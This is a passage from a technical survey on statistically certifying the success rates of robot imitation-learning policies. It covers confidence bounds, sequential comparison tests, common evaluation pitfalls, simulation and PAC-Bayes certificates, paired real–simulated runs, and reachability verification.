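Vincent and colleagues checked both kinds of bound on five simulated tasks, using a separate cloned policy for each. After training, they changed some colors in every scene, for example making the can lime green and the floor beige in one task. They estimated the true performance in each changed scene from 1,000 rollouts. They then computed 100 separate bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and counted how many were correct.

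| Task | Correct bounds on the success rate | Correct bounds on the score distribution | Predicted shortage (points) | Measured shortage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 97 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Lift | 94 | 97 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Square | 90 | 91 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Tool hang | 97 | 96 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Transport | 96 | 96 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

A correct 95% procedure produces 90 or fewer about 3% of the time, so one result as low as Square's 90 among ten is not alarming. Reporting the observed distribution of scores without an offset was too optimistic about half the time.

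The new colors greatly reduced performance on Can and Square but did little harm on the other three tasks. Nothing obvious about the tasks explains why a lime-green can is a problem when a blue cube is not. This is a good reason to test a clone in a new setting instead of guessing how well it will generalize.

The clone controlling the real ice-pouring arm was trained with no other objects on the table, then tested in two settings with objects added. When none of the added objects were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which doesn't use a random number, would be almost the same, at 64.0%. With a second red object on the table, the clone succeeded in only 4 of 50 runs, and the bound was 3.5%. The arm still tended to move toward the red cup but often failed to grasp it. An owner who requires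 a 60% success rate could accept the clone for the first setting but not for the second.

In the first setting, the bound is 64%, 12 points below the observed success rate of 76%. This is much closer to measured performance than the bounds derived from demonstrations for continuous actions, which are usually vacuous for tasks of this length. Each setting required 50 supervised runs.

### Stopping early without cheating

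Computing the bound after every run and stopping once it is high enough raises the chance of a false certificate above the permitted 5%. Suppose a clone succeeds in exactly half of its runs, and a tester wants to certify a success rate above 50%. Five successes in the first five runs would be enough, as would 7 in 8 or 9 in 11. A tester who checks the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run has about a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate within 20 runs, and is certain to issue one eventually if testing continues without limit.

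Sequential tests let a tester check the results after every run. To test whether a clone succeeds more than 60% of the time, the tester can start with an evidence value of 1, multiply it by 4/3 after each success, and halve it after each failure. If the true success rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 · 4/3 + 0.4 · 1/2 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. In either case, Ville's inequality implies that the evidence value has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 60%.

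If the clone's true success rate is 80%, this typically takes about 33 runs. But a series of 38 successes and 12 failures ends with an evidence value of 13.7, which is not enough unless the value reached 20 earlier. The same result certified a success rate of at least 64.1% when the researchers had fixed the number of runs in advance. The option to stop at any time can reduce what the same runs certify, so it is useful mainly when the clone may turn out to be much better than required.

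Running this kind of test against every possible success rate at once produces a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with a 95% probability that all of them are correct. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that any evaluation that stops early report a confidence sequence rather than an interval designed for a fixed number of runs.

### Comparing two policies

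Most sequential tests in robotics are designed for the related question of whether a new policy is better than an old one. A simple way to answer it is to bound each policy's performance separately. Vincent and colleagues did this with published results for two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings. In each setting, the 97.5% lower bound for RT-2 was above the 97.5% upper bound for VC-1, so each comparison favors RT-2 with 95% confidence. This method also shows how good each policy is, which a standard test for a difference does not.

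Detecting a small difference between two policies' success rates takes many runs. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent runs per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both policies from the same starting arrangements reduces the number of runs needed. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference.

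*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing the success rates of two policies. The tester chooses a maximum number of runs, and STEP spreads the permitted error probability evenly over them. Before testing starts, a computer works out which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each pair of runs. It makes this set as large as possible while keeping the chance of a false conclusion within the amount allowed so far, whatever success rate the two policies share. The table shows how many runs per policy STEP needed on results the researchers had already collected. The confidence level was 95% for the real robots and 99% for each simulated task.

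| Comparison | Observed success rates | Runs collected per policy | Runs needed by STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
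| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The three simulated tasks together took 392 runs per policy instead of 1,500. The carrot comparison had no similar reduction, and it would need a budget of about 500 runs per policy to reach a decision if the observed rates were the true ones. For towel folding, the researchers chose five starting arrangements and repeated each ten times, so the conclusion applies to those five.

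STEP works only with success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. The evidence again starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly one pair of runs can change the evidence. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in, but always sets it before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence can't be expected to grow, so reaching 20 again justifies a conclusion with 95% confidence.

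The researchers applied N-SCORE to the Toyota data, in which evaluators had given partial credit for completing steps of a task. On real robots, five comparisons took 286 runs in total with N-SCORE, compared with 376 with STEP using only success and failure, and 500 in the original plan. In simulation, the totals were 598, 1,280 and 2,000. If a comparison never reached a decision, these totals include its full planned number of runs. For cutting an apple, partial credit separated the policies after 29 runs each, while success and failure alone did not separate them in 50.

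Most of this saving comes from the more informative score. An older sequential method that also accepts partial credit needed 260 runs on the real robots, slightly fewer than N-SCORE. N-SCORE did better on continuous scores. In a comparison of four policies using crowd-sourced real-robot data, it separated all of them in 1,419 runs, while the older method used 1,881 and could not separate one pair.

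A test that gives partial credit could also rank a policy that rarely completes the whole task, like the pancake flipper described earlier, above one that completes it more often. An owner who needs completed tasks should therefore still bound the success rate.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four robot policies by their whole distribution of time to success, counting unrecoverable failures as infinitely long. With 25 and 30 rollouts per policy and object, a test on these distributions separated two closely matched pairs of policies that success rates at a fixed time limit could not separate with the same data. But three different policies ranked first depending on how the distributions were reduced to a single number, so a significant difference between two distributions doesn't show which policy is better for a particular job.

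### What robot papers report

Most published evaluations are too small to support precise claims. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on real robots from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Estimating one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 runs.

The practice continues in papers from 2026. *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over ten runs per task for a humanoid robot, without intervals. Its best result is 93.3% of the available points, for moving a box. If the ten runs were i.i.d., the exact distribution bound described above would certify an average of only about 56%. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each policy once in each of five fixed scenes per task. Even if the scenes were random draws, five successes would certify a success rate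 of only 55%.

*HABIT* (2026) uses 20 runs per condition and reports no error bars, on the grounds that more runs would be impractical. But 20 runs are enough to compute a confidence bound. For example, 16 successes in 20 i.i.d. runs give a lower bound of about 60% on the success rate. A more serious obstacle is that the researchers chose the test arrangements to cover representative cases instead of drawing them at random. This can make comparisons more consistent, but it leaves unclear which population a bound would describe.

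Some researchers report the uncertainty in their success rates. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives 95% intervals for 30 real runs per task. Its method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 runs, with an interval from 66% to 93%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, states that ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points in either direction when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for claims about individual tasks.

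### How the procedure goes wrong

Unplanned stopping often shows in the number of runs. Testing one policy 23 times and another 31 times, with each series ending in a success, suggests that someone stopped when the results looked good. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing conditions before testing begins. Discarding failed runs as "technical problems" has an effect similar to unplanned stopping, so the plan should also define which problems justify repeating a run.

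Choosing the best version of a clone on the test runs is as misleading as choosing it on the held-out demonstrations. Suppose a tester runs 20 saved versions ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one version succeeds nine or more times is 19%. If one does, the tester would certify a success rate of at least 61% for a version that succeeds half the time. The error shows up when the chosen version does worse in a second series of runs. The simplest remedy is to choose the version first and compute the bound only from new runs. Otherwise, the tester needs the same correction as for held-out demonstrations, which lowers the bound for ten successes in ten runs from 74% to 55%.

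Conditions can also change during testing. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy's completion rate changed by 22 points depending on whether the camera and the box of objects were on the same side or opposite sides, which was more than the difference between the two best policies. Huang and colleagues put their robot's workspace in a photographic light box to keep the lighting constant. The Toyota team's evaluators didn't know which policy was running, and they tested all the policies from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next. This order keeps the comparison fair even if daylight fades, because the change affects every policy about equally, but the absolute success rates may not hold in other lighting.

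A tester can look for such changes by plotting the results in order or by repeating a few fixed arrangements at intervals. Kress-Gazit and colleagues noticed the change after their lab's reorganization only because they had kept the original arrangements for the shirt-folding task. A gradual decline is hard to detect in 50 runs, so a steady-looking plot is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Results can also depend on one another, as the steps of a demonstration do. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, the robot moved many objects in each rollout, and an awkward starting arrangement could affect all of them. Arkhangelskiy therefore computes the uncertainty from whole rollouts.

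If a paper reports six independent 95% bounds, one for each task, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 26%. For all six to hold with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error by six, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Ten successes in ten runs then give a lower bound of 62% on each task's success rate. The Toyota team applied this correction to the pairs of policies within each task but not across tasks, and noted that this left the overall error rate uncontrolled. The problem is worst when a paper highlights only its most impressive task, because readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

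Finally, the score can be wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. The same five scenes succeeded immediately for every policy, so the researchers attributed the error to the benchmark and excluded those scenes. On real robots, the people labeling the runs can make mistakes. When separate reviewers checked about a quarter of the Toyota team's real runs, they found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success labels. At that error rate, even 299 recorded successes in a row wouldn't be convincing evidence of a 99% success rate.

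## Using simulation to obtain or tighten a bound

A simulator can run thousands of pours overnight without anyone refilling the cup, and the calculations for test runs apply unchanged to simulated runs. If the clone succeeds in 40 of 50 runs, the exact binomial lower bound on its success rate is 68% with 95% confidence. If it succeeds in 8,000 of 10,000 simulated runs, the bound is 79.3%, less than a point below the observed rate. However, this second bound covers only the clone's success rate in the simulator. Applying it to a real kitchen requires either an assumption about how closely the simulator matches reality or some real runs to measure the difference.

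### Bounds from simulated rollouts

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces one cost per run. Their bounds depend on the number of runs and the permitted error probability δ, but not on the complexity of the robot or of the contact between objects. They use the exact binomial bound for a failure probability. For the other measures, the tester sorts the n costs from the lowest, J₁, to the highest, Jₙ.

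The bound on the value-at-risk is one of these sorted costs, and the tester picks it with the same binomial calculation as for scores under sampled reward functions. The bound on the mean is

ε · J_max + (k/n − ε) · Jₖ + (1/n) · Σ Jᵢ, with ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where the sum runs over i > k, and k is the smallest index for which k/n is at least ε. In effect, the formula takes the cheapest share ε of the runs and charges each of them the highest possible cost, J_max. The tester has to know J_max in advance. Otherwise, one run in a million could have a cost so large that it dominates the true mean, and the sample would probably not include it. The bound on the conditional value-at-risk makes the same replacement and then averages only the worst runs.

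Consider again the clone that spills 2 grams of ice in 90% of pours, 20 grams in 8% and 200 grams in 2%. Suppose the cup holds 300 grams and the simulated runs happen to match these shares exactly. The bounds at 95% confidence are then:

| Quantity | True value in the simulator | Bound from 100 runs | Bound from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spill | 7.4 g | 43.9 g | 11.0 g |
| Value-at-risk, 95% level | 20 g | 200 g | 20 g |
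| Conditional value-at-risk, 95% level | 92 g | 300 g (vacuous) | 161 g |
| Probability of a 200-gram spill | 2% | 6.2% | 2.2% |

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager saw a similar pattern with simulated walking, running and swimming robots. They computed each of four bounds 1,000 times at 80% confidence, using 100 new rollouts each time, and all four held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on value-at-risk and failure probability were quite tight, while those on the mean and conditional value-at-risk were looser.

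### When the simulator is wrong

These bounds assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, including the randomness in its starting conditions and physical parameters. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager acknowledge that this never quite holds, and they derive versions that allow for a stated gap g, which limits how much more often the real system exceeds any given cost than the simulator does. For a failure probability, the correction is to add g to the bound, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it. If the real success rate could be up to 10 percentage points lower than the simulated one, the clone with 8,000 successes in 10,000 runs is certified at 69.3% instead of 79.3%.

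Ignoring the gap becomes more dangerous as the number of simulated runs grows. Suppose a tester bounds the value-at-risk at the 95% level without allowing for a gap of one percentage point. With 100 simulated runs, the guaranteed confidence falls to 91%. With 10,000 runs, it falls below 0.1%, because the bound lies so close to the simulator's value-at-risk that a small gap can put the real value-at-risk above it.

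Vincent, Feldman and Schwager suggest choosing g from past experience or by comparing simulated and real costs. The comparison requires real runs, and if g is guessed from experience, the certificate is only as reliable as that guess.

Simulation also makes it easy to try many policies and keep the one with the best bound, but this selection makes the bound less reliable. In one experiment, researchers generated 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each plan 30 times and kept the one with the lowest 80% bound on its value-at-risk. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen bound held less than 80% of the time. If all 20 plans had been equally good, the guaranteed confidence would have been only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. When they computed each bound at 98.9% confidence instead, the chosen bound held at least 80% of the time.

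Tuning is harder to correct for, because an engineer who adjusts a policy's parameters after every batch of simulations is choosing among infinitely many policies.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") makes it possible to certify a policy on the same environments used to tune it. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applied it to robots that must work in new environments, such as one with an unfamiliar mug.

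The method works with a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing the training environments, the engineer fixes a prior distribution P₀. The engineer then draws N environments at random from the population of interest and uses them to find a better distribution, P. Costs lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments, every possible P satisfies

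C(P) ≤ C_N(P) + √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / (2N) )

- C(P) is the expected cost in a new environment for a policy drawn at random from P.
- C_N(P) is the average cost of such policies on the N training environments.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far tuning has moved the distribution away from the prior.
- The logarithm accounts for the chance that the N environments are unrepresentative.

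The proof starts with a single policy chosen in advance. Let c be its true expected cost and ĉ its average cost on the N environments, and measure the distance between them by

kl(ĉ‖c) = ĉ · ln(ĉ/c) + (1 − ĉ) · ln( (1 − ĉ)/(1 − c) )

Averaged over all possible draws of the environments, e^(N·kl(ĉ‖c)) is at most 2√N. This remains true if we also average over policies drawn from the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the draw. By Markov's inequality, the average over the prior then exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ. Switching from the prior to P adds at most KL(P‖P₀) on a logarithmic scale, so that

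N · kl( C_N(P) ‖ C(P) ) ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)

The simpler formula with the square root follows because kl(ĉ‖c) is always at least 2(c − ĉ)².

The divergence replaces the correction for choosing among a fixed number of policies. If the prior gives equal probability to 20 policies and P puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0. If P differs only slightly from the prior, the divergence is much smaller, even if the prior covers infinitely many policies.

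The bound can be loose even without tuning. For N = 500 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.41, and √(8.41/1,000) is 0.092. The simple formula therefore adds 9.2 percentage points to the average cost even if P equals P₀, so it cannot certify a success rate above 90.8%. Solving the kl inequality directly gives a tighter bound when failures are rare. It adds only 1.7 points if P equals P₀ and the policies never fail in the 500 environments.

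Using 1,000 training environments, Majumdar and colleagues certified that a simulated ground vehicle would cross a field of obstacles without a collision in at least 87.9% of new environments. For grasping, they certified a success rate of 70.6% using 2,000 training objects. A drone policy tuned on 1,000 simulated environments was certified at 88.6% and succeeded in 18 of 20 test flights on a real drone. This result is consistent with the certificate but only weakly supports it, because one can certify a success rate of only 72% from 18 successes in 20 i.i.d. runs.

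### Certifying imitation with PAC-Bayes

Ren and colleagues describe their results as the first attempt at such guarantees for imitation-learned robot policies with camera input, complicated dynamics and neural networks. Their method first trains a network on demonstrations to take the robot's observation and a short list of random numbers, z, that determines which demonstrated behavior it produces. For a mug, for example, different values of z lead to grasps at different points along the rim. The prior P₀ is the standard normal distribution over z.

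The network's weights then stay fixed while a search algorithm tries values of z in the simulated training environments and adjusts only the mean and spread of their distribution to improve the bound. Because z contains five or ten numbers, the divergence stays small, though the network has many more parameters. For the easier of two box-pushing tasks, the published means and spreads give a divergence of 5.4, equivalent to choosing the best of about 220 policies. With 1,000 environments and an average training cost of about 6.3%, the simple formula would give a guarantee of 85.3%, and the tighter version gives the reported 88.8%.

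The bound still holds if the demonstrations are imperfect, but the resulting poor prior leads to higher costs, a larger divergence or both. The training environments must not be ones used to build the prior, because the proof requires the prior to be independent of them.

All the certificates in the table hold with 99% confidence. The rates measured in simulation come from separate test environments, 500 for the mug task and 2,000 for the other tasks.

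| Task | Training environments | Certified | Clone before tuning | After tuning, simulated | After tuning, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 500 | 86.1% | 84.2% | 92.9% | – |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 84.2% | 93.7% | 80.0%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 2,000 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% | – |
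| Pushing boxes, hard | 500 | 75.4% | 74.9% | 86.3% | – |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 74.9% | 86.4% | 80.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 2,000 | 81.0% | 74.9% | 86.4% | – |
| Driving past furniture | 500 | 72.3% | 65.4% | 79.1% | – |
| Driving past furniture | 1,000 | 74.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% | – |

In simulation, the certificates lie 4 to 11 percentage points below the measured rates, which is close enough to be useful and far better than the bounds derived from demonstrations alone. Tuning also greatly raised the success rate that could be certified. If the untuned mug-grasping clone had succeeded in 83.3% of the same 500 environments, the tighter formula would have certified only about 76%.

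A varied prior helps the search. In the driving task, two priors performed about equally well before tuning, but the one that tried different routes led to a final success rate of 79.9%, compared with 70.6% for the one that always chose the same gap between the furniture.

The certificate applies to a robot that draws a new z for every run. If the owner draws one z and keeps it, that policy could perform worse than the average. Ren and colleagues divided 50 mug shapes among demonstrations, training and testing, and rescaled them to produce more mugs. Strictly, the certificate therefore covers only rescaled versions of the training shapes, not mugs in general. The high success rate on mugs made from the test shapes suggests that this limitation mattered little here.

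The simulator only approximates the conditions of the hardware runs. For the easier pushing task, the real arm succeeded in 12, 13 and 14 of 15 runs in three sets of experiments, so two sets fell below the certified 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. Chance could also explain it, since an arm that succeeds 88.8% of the time would succeed in 12 or fewer of 15 runs almost a quarter of the time. The certified figure is also based on a cost that depends on how far the box ends up from the target, so it may not be directly comparable with a count of complete successes. The certificate does not apply to the real arm without a further assumption about the simulator.

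### Would a separate test have been better?

The tuned mug policy succeeded in 492 of 500 test environments (98.4%). If these runs are treated as i.i.d., the exact binomial lower bound on its success rate is about 96.6% at 99% confidence. The PAC-Bayes certificate for the same policy was 93.0%.

The separate test gives a tighter bound because the engineer didn't use its environments for tuning, so the bound needs no correction for divergence from the prior. The binomial calculation is also exact, whereas the PAC-Bayes proof uses inequalities. But the test requires 500 additional environments. With only 500 in total, the engineer could tune on 250 and test on the other 250. If the resulting policy still succeeded in 98.4% of tests, the binomial bound would be about 95.4%, still higher than the PAC-Bayes bound of 93.0%, but tuning on half the data might produce a worse policy.

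A separate test is therefore usually better when the policy is finished and the simulator can generate new environments freely. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are scarce, for example when each one is a scan of a real home. The search algorithm can also optimize the bound, which penalizes overfitting, and an engineer can still test the resulting policy separately. A later section covers PAC-Bayes bounds designed to hold when deployment conditions differ from those in training.

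### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

In prediction-powered inference, a tester does a small number of real runs and simulates each one from the same starting conditions. The differences between the paired results give an estimate of the simulator's bias, which the tester then subtracts from the results of a much larger set of simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues developed this approach for robot policies under the name SureSim.

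Let Yᵢ be the real score in the i-th of n paired runs and fᵢ the simulated score for the same conditions. With M further simulated runs, the two-stage estimate of the real mean score is

(1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/M) · Σ fⱼ

The left-hand sum covers the pairs and the right-hand sum covers the additional simulations. If both sets of conditions are random draws from the same population, the simulator's bias cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the simulator is. The main version of SureSim instead averages the simulated scores over all n + M runs, which uses the data more efficiently.

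Suppose the ice-pouring arm succeeds in 30 of 50 real runs (60%) and in 37 of 50 simulated runs with the same arrangements (74%). In 1,000 further simulated runs, it succeeds 80% of the time. The correction is 60% − 74% = −14 points, so the two-stage estimate is 80% − 14 points = 66%. This is higher than the 60% from the real runs alone because the simulated arm succeeded less often on the 50 paired arrangements than on the other 1,000, which suggests that the real test happened to include unusually difficult arrangements.

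How much this helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual runs. Suppose the real and simulated arms both succeed in 29 of the 50 pairs, both fail in 12, only the simulated arm succeeds in 8, and only the real arm succeeds in 1. The typical error of the estimate is then 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the real runs alone. Reaching 5.8 with only real runs would take about 71 of them. With many simulated runs, the method helps only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores themselves. When real and simulated scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them; in this example, it is 0.63.

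SureSim computes its confidence interval with a method that is valid for any number of runs and requires only that scores fall within known limits. In the two-stage version, the tester computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds them. Badithela and colleagues recommend giving about 90% of the permitted error probability to the correction, because it is estimated from far fewer runs.

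### What the pairs saved

Badithela and colleagues tested a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a toy tomato on a plate. They measured how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. For each object, they averaged the real scores over five starting positions. They then repeatedly drew 60 of the objects as the paired set and added as many as 700 simulated objects.

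The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding simulations to the real runs cut the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, this saved more than 25% of the hardware trials that real runs alone would have needed to reach the same width. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy further trained on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

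Another test of π₀ excluded the most difficult of four starting positions, and the simulations didn't help at all. The policy did well from the other three, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. The correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05, and the differences between paired scores varied more than the real scores did. The simulator's usefulness for a given policy can therefore depend on the population of conditions.

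Even with a good simulator, adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point. Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking within about the first 5,000. Nearly all the uncertainty that remained came from the 60 pairs.

To improve the correlation without extra real runs, the researchers used the same random seed for the policy in both runs of a pair. They also simulated 20 slightly different starting positions within a 2-centimeter square around each real one and averaged the results. To protect against a useless simulator, a tester can divide the permitted error probability between SureSim and an interval from the real runs alone, and use both.

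The experiments don't fully satisfy the method's main assumption. No large collection of objects with matching physical and digital versions exists, so the researchers couldn't draw both the paired and the additional objects from one. Instead, they modeled their own objects from photographs for the pairs and took the additional ones from an existing library, leaving out those with no counterpart among the real objects. If the library objects are easier to grasp on average, the estimate will be too high, and this error won't show up in the pairs because they contain only the researchers' own objects.

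Badithela and colleagues also checked the confidence intervals by treating one simulator as reality and a second, with different lighting, as the simulation. The correlation between the two simulators was about 0.97, far higher than in any comparison with a real robot. This check tests the statistical procedure well, but it doesn't test whether library objects can stand in for real ones.

### A protocol for comparing laboratories

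*Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (He-Yang Xu, Pengyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-stage estimator in MetaFine, a framework for testing precise manipulation. The MetaFine platform chooses the population of conditions and draws the paired arrangements, so a laboratory can't pick easy ones. The laboratory scans its workspace, and software turns the scan into a simulated scene. The laboratory then runs every arrangement in simulation and the paired ones on its robot as well.

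The researchers tried this with two policies that had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each policy, they collected three sets of 20 pairs, 1,000 additional simulated runs, and 300 real runs as a reference.

| Policy | Real runs only, three sets of 20 | Corrected estimates | Reference from 300 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

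For π₀.₅, the standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6, and the largest error from 10 points to 6. For π₀, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 points to 2.9.

These improvements may not recur with other pairs. For π₀.₅, the simulated and real outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs. At that rate, a corrected estimate from 20 pairs should typically vary by about 12 points, which is more than the 10 points expected from 20 real runs alone. For π₀, with 15 disagreements, the correction should make almost no difference. Chance therefore probably explains much of the close agreement among the three sets. The protocol calls for confidence intervals, but the validation reports only point estimates, so it doesn't show what level of performance a laboratory could certify with 20 pairs.

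### Video models as simulators

Building a physics simulation of a kitchen takes a lot of work. An alternative is a video world model, which generates the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions. The bounds from simulated rollouts apply to such a model too, but they cover only the clone's success rate in the generated videos.

These models may generate a success where the real robot would fail, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, found that existing video models reproduced failed runs less accurately than successful ones. In one example, a model without their additional training left a cup hanging in the air after the gripper opened. For that training, they altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by reopening the gripper too early, and rewarded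 the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. This nearly closed the accuracy gap between failed and successful runs.

They then compared the model's predictions with real results for six robot policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The model received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions and generated a video of the run. GPT-5 judged whether the video showed a success. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They put the policies in the same order as the real rates, except for a tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

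This is impressive evidence that the model can rank policies, but a correlation doesn't bound the error in any one policy's estimated success rate. Suppose six policies succeed 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and an evaluator estimates their success rates at 45%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The correlation is 1, yet the evaluator overstates the worst policy's success rate by 25 points.

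The average error of 2.4 points is more informative, but it describes six policies that the researchers had already tested. A seventh policy could fail in a way that the video model doesn't reproduce or that GPT-5 misses. With only six policies, the correlation of 0.983 has a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.998 under the usual statistical assumptions. The real success rates, each measured over 90 sessions, are also uncertain by up to about 10 points in either direction.

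Paired runs could turn the model's results into a confidence bound, but this would depend on a different correlation from the one Tu and colleagues report. Theirs compares average success rates between policies, while the method behind SureSim needs the model's results to correlate with real results across individual runs of the same policy. A model could give the right average for every policy even if its results on individual runs were unrelated to the real ones. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the paired differences would then have twice the variance of the real scores, and using the model would make the estimate less precise.

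Another limitation is that the comparison gave the model fixed action sequences. A policy normally chooses each action based on the latest camera image, so its complete action sequence exists only once it has been run. To supply the additional simulated runs that SureSim requires, the clone would have to choose its actions from the generated images. Small errors in those images could then affect its next actions and compound over the run, which the comparison doesn't test.

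## Verifying the policy against a model of the system

Even a large sample of simulated rollouts may miss the runs that fail. Given equations for the system and limits on its disturbances, a tester can instead try to prove a statement about every starting state in a region. For some systems, the equations also give the lowest cost any controller could achieve, so the tester can compare the learned policy with the best possible controller instead of with an expert who may be suboptimal. Either result applies to the real robot only if the model covers everything the robot can do.

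### Following every start at once

Reachability analysis simulates a whole set of states instead of a single run. It starts from the allowed initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run can reach one within the time covered. The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so the analysis uses simpler, larger sets that contain them. A proof of safety based on the larger sets is still valid, but they may include unsafe states that the system never reaches, so the analysis can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

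Without correction, the gripper's deviation d from its path would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. The clone subtracts a fifth of the deviation, so the next deviation is 1.1d − 0.2d = 0.9d. From any start within 2 millimeters of the path, the deviation after ten steps is therefore at most 0.7 millimeters. Analyzing the robot and the clone separately gives a much looser bound. In the first step, 1.1d lies between −2.2 and 2.2 and the clone's action lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so adding the two ranges allows a deviation of up to 2.6 millimeters. After ten steps, the bound is 27.6 millimeters, because this calculation ignores that the clone always corrects in the opposite direction to the deviation.

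One remedy is to split the starting states into small cells and analyze each separately. With 100 cells, the bound after ten steps falls to just under 1 millimeter. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. An arm with seven joint positions and seven joint velocities would need 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸, cells at the same resolution.

Another remedy is to analyze the robot and the network jointly over several steps, which preserves the link between deviation and correction but takes far more computation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that tools that encode the dynamics and the network in one large optimization problem don't scale to large networks, while tools that pass sets from step to step lose too much precision. Their method combines the two ideas, but they still call scale the central obstacle because current tools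 can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real applications.

The calculation can also run backward, from the unsafe states to every state that could lead to them. Researchers have studied this direction less, partly because earlier methods scaled poorly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions and reports much better results than earlier tools on a set of benchmarks. A related technique, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to cause a failure and calculates the starting states from which the controller can still avoid one. The traditional version uses a grid over all states, so its computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

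### Lyapunov functions and invariant regions

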